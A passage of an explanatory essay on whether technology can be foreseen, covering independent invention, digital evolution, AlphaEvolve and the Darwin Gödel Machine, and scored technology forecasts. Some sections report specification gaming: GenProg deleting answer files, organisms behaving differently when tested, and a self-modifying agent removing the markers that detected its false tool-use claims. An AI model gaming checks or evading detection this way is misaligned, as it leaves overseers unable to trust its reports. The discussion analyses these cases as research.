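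A list of coincidences also can't show how common they are, because it leaves out inventions that only one person made. The engineer and writer Brian Potter tried to correct this by checking about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on Wikipedia's timeline of important inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), he found more than one plausibly independent effort for 105 of them (55 per cent). For 72 (38 per cent), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. The share with more than one effort hardly changed over the period, so by this measure invention did not become more dependent on particular individuals as technology advanced.

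Ordinary discoveries repeat much less often. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects several estimates:

| Kind of work | How often others did the same thing independently |
|---|---|
| Research projects of scientists surveyed in 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| United States patent applications, 1996–2012 | 0.02% |

The first figure is inferred from the 1.2 per cent of scientists who said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. The last comes from formal disputes over who invented something first, so it probably misses many cases.

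Clancy uses such figures to imagine rerunning history without a particular discovery. If each year there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance that somebody else makes it, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is 67 to 54 per cent (0.98²⁰ to 0.97²⁰). For an important discovery that attracts many researchers, the yearly chance might be 10 per cent, and the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 12 per cent. Clancy assumes the 10 per cent figure, but in structural biology the proteins that looked most important beforehand did attract far more teams. The discoveries most likely to be long delayed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

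### Shared information and broad descriptions

Simultaneous inventors usually read the same journals and buy the same parts. Lemley himself cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who attributes simultaneous invention to wide access to shared knowledge. Two inventors in 1876 are therefore more like two of Lenski's populations restarted from a late sample, after the enabling mutations, than two restarted from the ancestor. The fact that they made the same invention is evidence about the last step, but it is little evidence about whether the earlier steps had to happen.

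Research diverges when communication breaks down. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent from its pre-war level, and the subjects the two sides studied grew further apart each year. American and Soviet mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in the United States could help with, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on problems of that kind. Clancy takes these cases as evidence that an idea can be within reach for decades without anyone finding it.

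The number of repeats also depends on how broadly one describes an invention. Potter counts the steam turbine as a multiple invention because Gustaf de Laval built one in 1882 and Charles Parsons built another in 1884. But Laval's used jets of steam to spin one wheel very fast, while Parsons's passed the steam through many sets of blades in turn. They count as a repeat if the invention is described as "a turbine driven by steam", but not if it is described as "a turbine with many sets of blades". Potter also counts a 1926 patent for a transistor that its inventor probably never built and almost certainly couldn't have built with the materials available. The patent is reasonable evidence that somebody else would have had the idea, but weak evidence that they would have had a working transistor by the same date.

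### Farming, writing and states

The Americas provide a better rerun. People arrived there from Asia more than 14,000 years ago, before anyone had started farming, and had almost no contact with the Old World until 1492. They still developed farming, cities, writing and states. *Current Perspectives and the Future of Domestication Studies* (Greger Larson and colleagues, 2014) counts at least eleven regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals. *Territorial Expansion and Primary State Formation* (Charles Spencer, 2010) lists six places where the first states arose without an existing state to copy: Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus Valley, China, Mesoamerica and Peru.

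The table compares two of these histories, with approximate dates.

| | Mesopotamia and its neighbours | Mesoamerica |
|---|---|---|
| First staple cereals | Wheat and barley, 8500 BCE | Maize, 6700 BCE |
| Large farm animals | Sheep, goats, cattle and pigs | None |
| First states | 3500 BCE | 300 BCE |
| First writing | 3200 BCE, for accounts | 900 to 300 BCE, largely for dates and rulers |
| Wheels | Carts | Small figurines only |

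In both regions, farming came thousands of years before states, plausibly because officials and soldiers depend on surplus food grown by others. Writing followed a less regular pattern, appearing after the first states in Mesopotamia but possibly before them in Mesoamerica. The Inca ran a large empire with records on knotted cords instead of conventional writing. Mesoamericans put wheels on figurines but had no animals that could pull a cart.

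These reruns are not fully independent either. Everyone had a human brain, a long common heritage of stone tools, fire and knowledge of plants, and the same change in climate. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that the ice-age climate was too dry and unstable for farming, and that the warmer, steadier conditions afterwards made farming almost certain. If they are right, the change in climate explains why no one farmed much earlier, but not why one region took about 5,000 years to get from farming cereals to forming states and the other more than 6,000.

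Someone in 1000 BCE who knew the history of Mesopotamia could have predicted that the maize farmers of Mexico would build states, and probably that they would find a way to keep records. That person would have had little idea when this would happen or what the script would look like, and might well have wrongly predicted carts. Even the correct predictions would depend on knowing an earlier case, and forecasters of a wholly new technology have none to study.

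## What evolving programs did that their makers did not expect

When researchers evolve programs in a computer, they write the rules themselves and can rerun the process as often as they like. They can't blame a surprise on lost records or on a history that happened only once, so these experiments test foresight more directly than studying fossils or old inventions does.

The computer copies a set of programs, changes some of the copies at random, keeps some as parents and repeats the process. To evolve a walking robot, for example, researchers might score each control program by how far the robot gets before it falls (a score called a fitness function), then copy the best ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this selection to breeding horses. Other experiments have no fitness function. Programs compete for memory and processor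 time, and those that copy themselves most successfully become common.

Evolving programs can surprise their makers by reaching a goal in an unexpected way, exploiting a loophole in how researchers measured the goal, or doing a new kind of activity that nobody asked for. New activities are the best evidence that programs evolve in unforeseen directions, because the other two kinds of surprise still raise the score that the researchers chose.

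### Tierra and its parasites

The American biologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and nobody scores them. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), he describes runs with a memory of 60,000 instructions, each started with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Copying flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Once the memory is about 80 per cent full, Tierra deletes programs, mostly old ones and those that have caused many errors.

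The original program uses short patterns of do-nothing instructions as labels. It finds the labels at its beginning and end, works out its length from their positions, and calls a copying routine that has its own label. In one mutant, a single flipped bit turned the copying routine's label into an end label. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring contained only those 45 and lacked the copying routine.

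A short program without a copying routine can't copy itself alone. But Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though they can't write in each other's memory. When the short program searched for a copying routine, it found one in a neighbour and used it. In runs that favoured small programs, this parasite could outcompete its hosts until they became scarce.

Some hosts evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Then hyper-parasites appeared. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, that code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length, so the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite from then on. After the parasites died out, 61-instruction programs evolved that could copy themselves only next to similar programs. Then 27-instruction programs evolved that exploited this cooperation.

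Ray specified a shared memory and a program that copied itself, and he hoped for diversity. Lehman and colleagues say he expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Parasitism was a new kind of activity, though probably foreseeable in outline. Someone who noticed that programs could run a neighbour's code, and that shorter programs had less to copy, might have guessed that some would lose the copying routine, though this is easier to say in hindsight. The hyper-parasites' method would have been much harder to guess.

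Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which Ray's laptop executed in less than an hour. After a few runs, he could expect them in the next one.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reports evolving a circuit for a set task, distinguishing a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He used 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire, with no clock or outside components. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones' cycles, and many people thought the task impossible.

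A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit. Thompson started with 50 random strings, tried each on the chip with five bursts of each tone, and scored it by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 came from combining and mutating good ones. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the circuit seemed to work perfectly.

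Thompson fixed the cells' outputs at constant values to find out which cells mattered. Only 32 affected the result, and some of these had no connected path to the output. He suggested that the unconnected cells acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

Engineers normally treat such cells as on-off switches, because modelling the detailed physics of every part would be impractical. Thompson's procedure tested whole circuits on a real chip, so it could keep any arrangement that worked. He had left out the usual design rules so that circuits could use the chip's physics. He therefore anticipated the general kind of solution, but he could not have worked out the particular circuit that met his goal.

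Thompson found that the circuit worked across the 10-degree range in which it had evolved and became less reliable outside it. Lehman and colleagues overstate this when they say that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

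### Elbows, empty lists and playing dead

In one case from Lehman and colleagues' collection, simulated evolution found an unexpected way for a six-legged robot to walk. Researchers wanted the robot to keep walking after damage, so they used simulated evolution to find the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot could not walk if no foot ever touched the ground, but the procedure found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The rules allowed this because they restricted only foot contact.

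GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code, produced several repairs that passed the tests without fixing the fault. Its fitness function is the number of tests the repaired software passes. In one case, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another, the tests compared the output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which every program got a perfect score. The people who wrote the tests had in mind human programmers, who would be unlikely to submit either repair.

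The computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered a loophole that was harder to close. He was studying how mutation affects digital organisms, which are self-copying programs like Ray's, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant at first but later rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they escaped deletion.

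Ofria had assumed that a short test would show how fast an organism copied itself in normal conditions. He made the test inputs random, like those in the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line as the organisms lived.

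### How common such surprises are

Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. They group their examples under 27 headings, 11 of which concern badly chosen scores or bugs. One of those 11 is really about an unexpected way of doing the intended task. Researchers had disabled a robot's gripper, but the robot hit a box in just the right way to force its fingers open and grasp the box. Most of the other headings cover unexpected designs or features that resemble those of living things.

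New kinds of activity are much rarer in the collection. Besides Tierra, the best candidate is an experiment in which small robots could signal with a blue light. Some robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and competing robots evolved to light up beside poison instead.

People can expect loopholes in general, though the details are hard to predict. Someone who knows that GenProg keeps whatever passes the tests can predict that it will sometimes keep a change that doesn't repair the software. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about such results but are still surprised.

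The collection does not show how often surprises occur. Its organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 from 90 submissions, and people whose experiments went as expected had nothing to send. Ninety surprises would be about one in 11 if the field had run 1,000 experiments, but fewer than one in 1,000 if it had run 100,000. Published papers, by contrast, understate how often surprises occur, because researchers usually fix the problem and report only the final, successful experiment.

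Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. It would be a stronger test to have researchers write down their predictions before each run and then count how many were wrong.

One experiment in the collection does give a frequency. Richard Lenski, who ran the bacterial experiment, and his colleagues used a system called Avida to see whether digital organisms would evolve the ability to tell whether two numbers are equal. About half of the populations did, each in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Some got there through mutations that at first reduced the organisms' fitness, in two cases by half. As with the bacteria, researchers who knew the frequency could have estimated how likely the ability was to appear, but could not have predicted which instructions would produce it.

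### Why most systems run out of novelty

The conjecture is that unforeseen developments keep coming, so occasional surprises are not enough to support it. Researchers use the term "open-ended evolution" for a process that keeps producing new kinds of things. Most evolving programs eventually stop producing them.

A system with a fixed goal may stop changing once it reaches that goal. After Thompson's circuit worked perfectly, he ran the process for about a thousand more generations and saw no change in the best circuit's behaviour. A limited environment has a similar effect. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) give the example of AdA, an AI agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its behaviour became less and less novel after about a month, partly because the tasks were not varied enough and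 partly because its neural network was too small.

Copying errors can also limit complexity. If one bit flips for every 1,000 instructions copied, a program of 80 instructions has an error in about one copy in 12, whereas a program of 1,000 averages one error per copy. Two of Ray's communities died out after their programs grew so long that they probably could no longer reproduce accurately.

Selection can remove the variation that evolution needs. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which mutation rates could evolve. Because most mutations are harmful, selection favoured programs that stopped mutating. This helped the programs at first but prevented later improvement.

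Novelty lasts longer if new organisms create opportunities for others. When Ray ran 20 sizes of self-copying program together without mutation, eight sizes remained after 30 million executed instructions. When he added a parasite, 16 remained, including the parasite. But his organisms always depended on the same processor time and memory, and their evolution did not steadily accelerate in long runs. Programs 80 to 89 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million more, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long took over, and Ray never saw substantially larger ones replace them in those runs.

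### Measuring open-endedness

A simple measure of novelty is the number of new types that appear in a given time. One of Ray's runs produced 366 sizes of program in 526 million instructions and another produced 1,180 in 2.56 billion, so the longer run averaged about a third fewer new sizes per million instructions. But counting sizes can overstate novelty, because a program of 81 instructions may do the same things as one of 80.

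In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard (1998) also measured how long each new type persisted and compared the results with a "shadow" version of the system in which survival was random. If a type lasts much longer than types in the shadow version, selection has probably preserved it, and the measure counts the new types that pass this test. By this measure, useful novelty seemed to grow without limit in the fossil record but not in the simulated ecology they studied. The fossil record has no shadow version, however, so the fossil result is weaker.

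Hughes and colleagues instead define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, with errors averaged over chance:

- Novelty: for every *t* and every later item *T*, there is a still later item *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: if the observer has seen more items, so that *t* < *t*′ < *T*, then ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

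The table gives invented errors for someone predicting a series of inventions.

| Inventions seen so far | Error on the 4th | Error on the 5th | Error on the 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The errors increase along each row because later inventions are harder to predict, and decrease down each column because the observer learns. Random noise on a television fails the novelty condition because viewers soon learn everything about its statistics. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition because watching earlier channels doesn't help viewers predict the next one.

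Whether something is open-ended depends on the observer. Aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for an alien who knows too much about flight to find anything new in them.

A system that meets this definition only partly fits the conjecture. Its distant future is hard to predict, but people who keep watching it get better at predicting each development as it approaches. The definition also doesn't require acceleration or large surprises. Prediction errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which keep rising but never reach 2, would satisfy the novelty condition.

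### When language models propose the changes

Because random changes break most ordinary programs, Ray had to design Tierra's instructions so that mutants would often still run. A language model trained on human-written code can propose more sensible changes. Google DeepMind introduced such a system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the model modifies some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

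AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. People had set the goal but had not expected the method. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reported that Google had already deployed AlphaEvolve in data centres, chip design and AI training.

Better proposals do not remove loopholes in the evaluator. The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked with AlphaEvolve, described a geometry problem that required certain distances between points to be equal. The evaluator allowed a tiny numerical error, and AlphaEvolve placed many points in almost the same spot, so that the differences between the distances fell within that error. Lehman and colleagues had collected a very similar case, in which physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and an evolutionary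 program put all the atoms at a single point.

People therefore still do much of the work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) states that a programmer has to supply instructions, starting code and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, and they too have to provide a starting algorithm and goals (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

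The method does not depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Good's idea of machines that design better machines. It started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examined its test results, proposed an improvement and rewrote its own code. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a later version might build on it.

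The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive did worse. One run on SWE-bench cost roughly $22,000, or about $275 for each new agent.

The improvements included better editing tools, ways to handle long texts and a step in which agents review proposed solutions. Software engineers could have foreseen most of these in outline. Zhang and colleagues kept the underlying language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parent agents unchanged, so the agents could improve only the software around the model. Whether such gains would speed up AI research as a whole is a separate question.

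Sakana AI, a company involved in the project, reported another unexpected loophole. In an experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one agent removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims, which made the problem seem to disappear.

Later systems leave less for people to decide in advance. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) adds Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself change, and calls such systems "fully open-ended". It mentions evidence of better performance in several fields, but this does not show that new kinds of behaviour keep appearing. To test that, researchers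 would have to keep a system running after its scores level off and check whether it still does things that informed observers fail to predict.

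## Scoring past forecasts of technology

People have published forecasts of technology for more than a century, and many of the dates they named have passed. Scoring these forecasts tests how well people foresee real technology rather than evolving programs. Published scores range from below 10 per cent to nearly 90 per cent, partly because the scorers followed different rules.

### What a fair score requires

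Forecasters should word a prediction so that people can later agree on whether it came true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples of good and bad wording. Anyone can check a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. But a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 is hard to judge, because it doesn't specify how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable.

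A forecast also needs a date, because without one it can never be proved wrong. Scorers can require the exact year or allow a margin, as long as they choose the rule before looking at the results.

Judges who know what happened tend to let that knowledge shape how they read vague statements. Scorers can reduce this bias by using several judges who work separately and don't know who made each forecast. They could also mix in randomly composed statements and count how many the judges accept as correct. Hindsight affects the choice of forecasts too, because people remember striking hits and embarrassing failures. A scorer should therefore use every forecast in a source or a random sample of them.

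A good score may only mean that the questions were easy, so it should be compared with a simple baseline. World population was growing by about 75 million a year in 1975, and a straight-line projection at that rate gives almost 6.0 billion for 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the projection was slightly closer than the published forecast of 6.35 billion.

Forecasters should also say how confident they are. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who always answers 50 per cent always scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty, because someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent expects to score 0.21 by saying so but 0.30 by claiming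 to be certain it will happen.

Accuracy is the measure of a forecast that matters here, because the conjecture is about what people can anticipate. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast can also succeed in other ways. For example, a warning may turn out false because people acted on it.

### Four studies and their hit rates

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the American military strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel grade them for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight experts graded each forecast from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for an absurd failure. A 2 meant that a good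 prediction had come true, and a 3 that it might still do so. Forecasts with an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate, and about 45 per cent met that standard. The rule is fairly strict, because a forecast given a 2 by five judges and a 3 by the other three would average 2.4 and fail, although most of the panel thought it had come true.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, which would make them extremely overconfident. If they gave each innovation a 90 per cent chance, their average Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each one a 50 per cent chance.

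Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied forecasts that gave a date for an event. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the date. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did, even though the rule gave them a wider margin.

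Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while expert forecasts were the most likely to describe events that eventually happened. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so general over-optimism does not explain the errors.

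Military forecasts did much better in Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources, mostly from the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields, giving partial credit for partial success. A statement counted as true if anyone in a technologically developed country had successfully tested a finished system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76.

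The fourth study, Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), covers 18 forecasts about mental health care made 30 years earlier. Thirteen (72 per cent) were right. Tossing a coin for each forecast would get at least 13 right about 5 per cent of the time.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Test of success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | Up to 33 | Average grade of 2 or better | About 45% |
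| Fye and colleagues | Dated events | 1–10 | Close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated events | 11 or more | Close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | About 20–30 | System exists by 2020 | 76% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 scenarios | 30 | Scenario came true or not, as predicted | 72% |

### Why the rates differ so much

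Suppose that in 1996 somebody predicted a robotic scout vehicle for 2020, and an army successfully tested one in 2008. The forecast is a success under Kott and Perconti's rule, because the vehicle exists by 2020, but a failure under Fye and colleagues' rule, because the vehicle arrived twelve years early and the margin is about seven years. The forecasting project TechCast uses the year when 30 per cent of potential users in industrial countries have adopted a technology, so one successful test would not count.

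The result depends on the measure, even within one study. Kott and Perconti get 81 per cent if they count statements that were at least half true, and 89 per cent if they count those that pointed to a promising line of research. They also left out statements that were too vague to grade, which probably raised the forecasters' scores. Some of their sources contradicted each other. One statement predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, and another predicted that no ground or air vehicle would have one. If no vehicle had one, the two statements produced one hit and one miss, which doesn't show much about foresight.

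A forecaster's score can depend as much on the judge as on the scoring rules. Kurzweil has claimed success for 127 of 147 predictions, or 86 per cent, including 12 that he considered essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong accepted about half of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and about a quarter of those for 2019. A grader who accepts only predictions that came true as written can score a public list of his predictions as low as 7 per cent.

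Some of Kurzweil's forecasts could be scored as right or wrong depending on how strict the judge was. In 2005 he wrote that by the end of the decade computers would disappear as distinct physical objects, with displays in our glasses and electronics in our clothes. Early products of both kinds existed by 2010, so a generous judge could have counted the forecast as correct, but a strict judge would have counted it as wrong because people still used laptops.

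By the strict standard, other well-known futurists are right no more than about 10 per cent of the time, and many of their predictions are too vague to grade. People with detailed knowledge of an industry have sometimes done much better. In the mid-1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote memos warning that the web browser could become a platform for other programs and so threaten Windows. But people remember those memos because they were right, so they don't show how often insiders predict correctly. In 2007, Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said there was no chance that the iPhone would get significant market share.

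Forecasts about computing were more accurate than other forecasts in three of the four studies. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, against less than half in other fields. Fye and colleagues also found higher accuracy for computers and robots. In the military study, forecasts about information technologies scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and protective equipment scored 0.65. These results count against the idea that more sophisticated technology is always harder to foresee. Albright's explanation is that computing already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, which forecasters could build on.

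These hit rates do not account for the technologies that nobody predicted, which the conjecture is mostly about. Suppose forecasters name ten technologies and six of them appear, along with fourteen important ones that nobody named. Their hit rate is 60 per cent, but they anticipated only 30 per cent of the important technologies. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count such omissions, which they consider as serious as false predictions. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives wireless telephony and computers as technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors and promoters. To measure omissions, a scorer would have to start from a list of the important technologies of, say, 2020 and check how many appeared in forecasts from the 1990s.

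### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasts of how fast a technology will change are easier to score because they are numerical. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year.

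Wright's law relates a product's cost to the total number of units built rather than to time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time that total doubled. If the cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling and the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs $80 and the four-thousandth costs $64.

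The two laws often give the same forecast. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by about 7 per cent a year, which is the kind of steady decline Moore's law predicts. The forecasts differ when growth in production speeds up or slows down. If a government doubles its orders for a new battery, the cost falls sooner under Wright's law, while under Moore's law it falls at the same rate regardless of the orders.

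Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several alternatives on past data for 62 technologies. For various past dates, they fitted each formula to the earlier data and compared its predictions with what followed. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' cost forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Good forecasts from Wright's law are therefore poor evidence that experience, rather than simply time, causes the improvement.

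### How far ahead cost can be predicted

A forecast of cost is more useful with a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one from a simple version of Moore's law:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, μ is the average yearly change in *y*ₜ, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. The model is a random walk with drift, so the cost isn't expected to return to its old trend line after a shock. If a shortage makes a product 10 per cent more expensive, the best forecast for every later year also rises by 10 per cent.

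To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the average yearly change over the past *m* years and assumes that it continues. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks accumulate. Each adds *K*² to the variance of the error, so τ years of them add *K*²τ.
- The estimate of the trend is itself inexact. An average over *m* years has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and using it for τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², which adds *K*²τ²/*m*.

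The variance of the forecast error is therefore:

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

Suppose *K* is 0.15, as for solar panels, and a forecaster has 20 past years of data and looks ten years ahead. The bracket is 10 + 100/20, or 15. Multiplying by 0.15² gives a variance of about 0.34, whose square root is 0.58. Because *y* is a logarithm, this means an error factor of *e*^0.58, or about 1.8. If the forecast is $100, the model gives roughly a two-in-three chance that the real cost will be between $56 and $179. Farmer and Lafond multiply the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) because *K* also has to be estimated from the data, but the error factor here is still about 1.8.

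Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past data, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the time horizon much as the formula predicted, but they were larger overall. The formula assumes that shocks are independent, but a shock in one year tends to be followed by another in the same direction. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predictions fitted the errors well. The correction raises the typical error in the example from a factor of 1.8 to about 2.2.

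The selection of technologies biases the results towards predictability. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear power. They made this choice using the complete records, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. The results therefore apply to technologies known to be improving, and a forecaster can't be sure that a new technology will be one of them.

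Technologies that improved faster also had more erratic costs. The table applies the simple formula to some of Farmer and Lafond's estimates, assuming 20 years of past data and a forecast 10 years ahead.

| Technology | *K* | Expected fall in cost over ten years | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (United States) | 0.02 | By a factor of 1.2 | A factor of 1.1 |
| Solar panels | 0.15 | By a factor of 2.7 | A factor of 1.8 |
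| Transistors | 0.24 | By a factor of about 150 | A factor of 2.5 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.83 | By a factor of about 4,400 | A factor of 25 |

This partly supports the conjecture, since the cost of a fast-changing technology is harder to predict in absolute terms. But the expected change in cost is also much greater. A forecaster who is wrong about DNA sequencing by a factor of 25 still knows that it will become far cheaper. On a logarithmic scale, the typical error is about 40 per cent of the expected change for milk and DNA sequencing, and about 20 per cent for transistors.

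By 2024, solar panel prices had fallen far below Farmer and Lafond's central forecast, but they were still just inside its 95 per cent range. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond predicted that the price would probably keep falling by about 10 per cent a year. They gave a 5 per cent chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. For 2024, their central forecast implies a price of about 27 cents in 2013 money, and the 95 per cent range went down to about 6 cents. Chinese manufacturers were exporting panels that year for around 10 cents, or about 7 cents in 2013 money. The comparison is rough, because export prices and the older price series don't measure quite the same thing.

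An extrapolation depends on the accuracy of the trend it starts from. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human life span every year, and would add more than a year every year within ten years. Life expectancy in the United States was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually, well below his starting figure, and it never came close to the rate he predicted.

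### Knowing the price but not the use

A correct forecast of a product's cost doesn't show how people will use it. The British futurist Patrick Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper and inferred that homes would have many of them, but people bought mobile phones instead.

Forecasters do sometimes foresee how a technology will be used, as well as how it will improve. Two of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list were satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. Satellites were already relaying television across the Atlantic in 1967, so a forecaster could see that stronger signals and cheaper receivers would let households do without the ground station. Home satellite broadcasting was a new way to deliver television, which people already watched.

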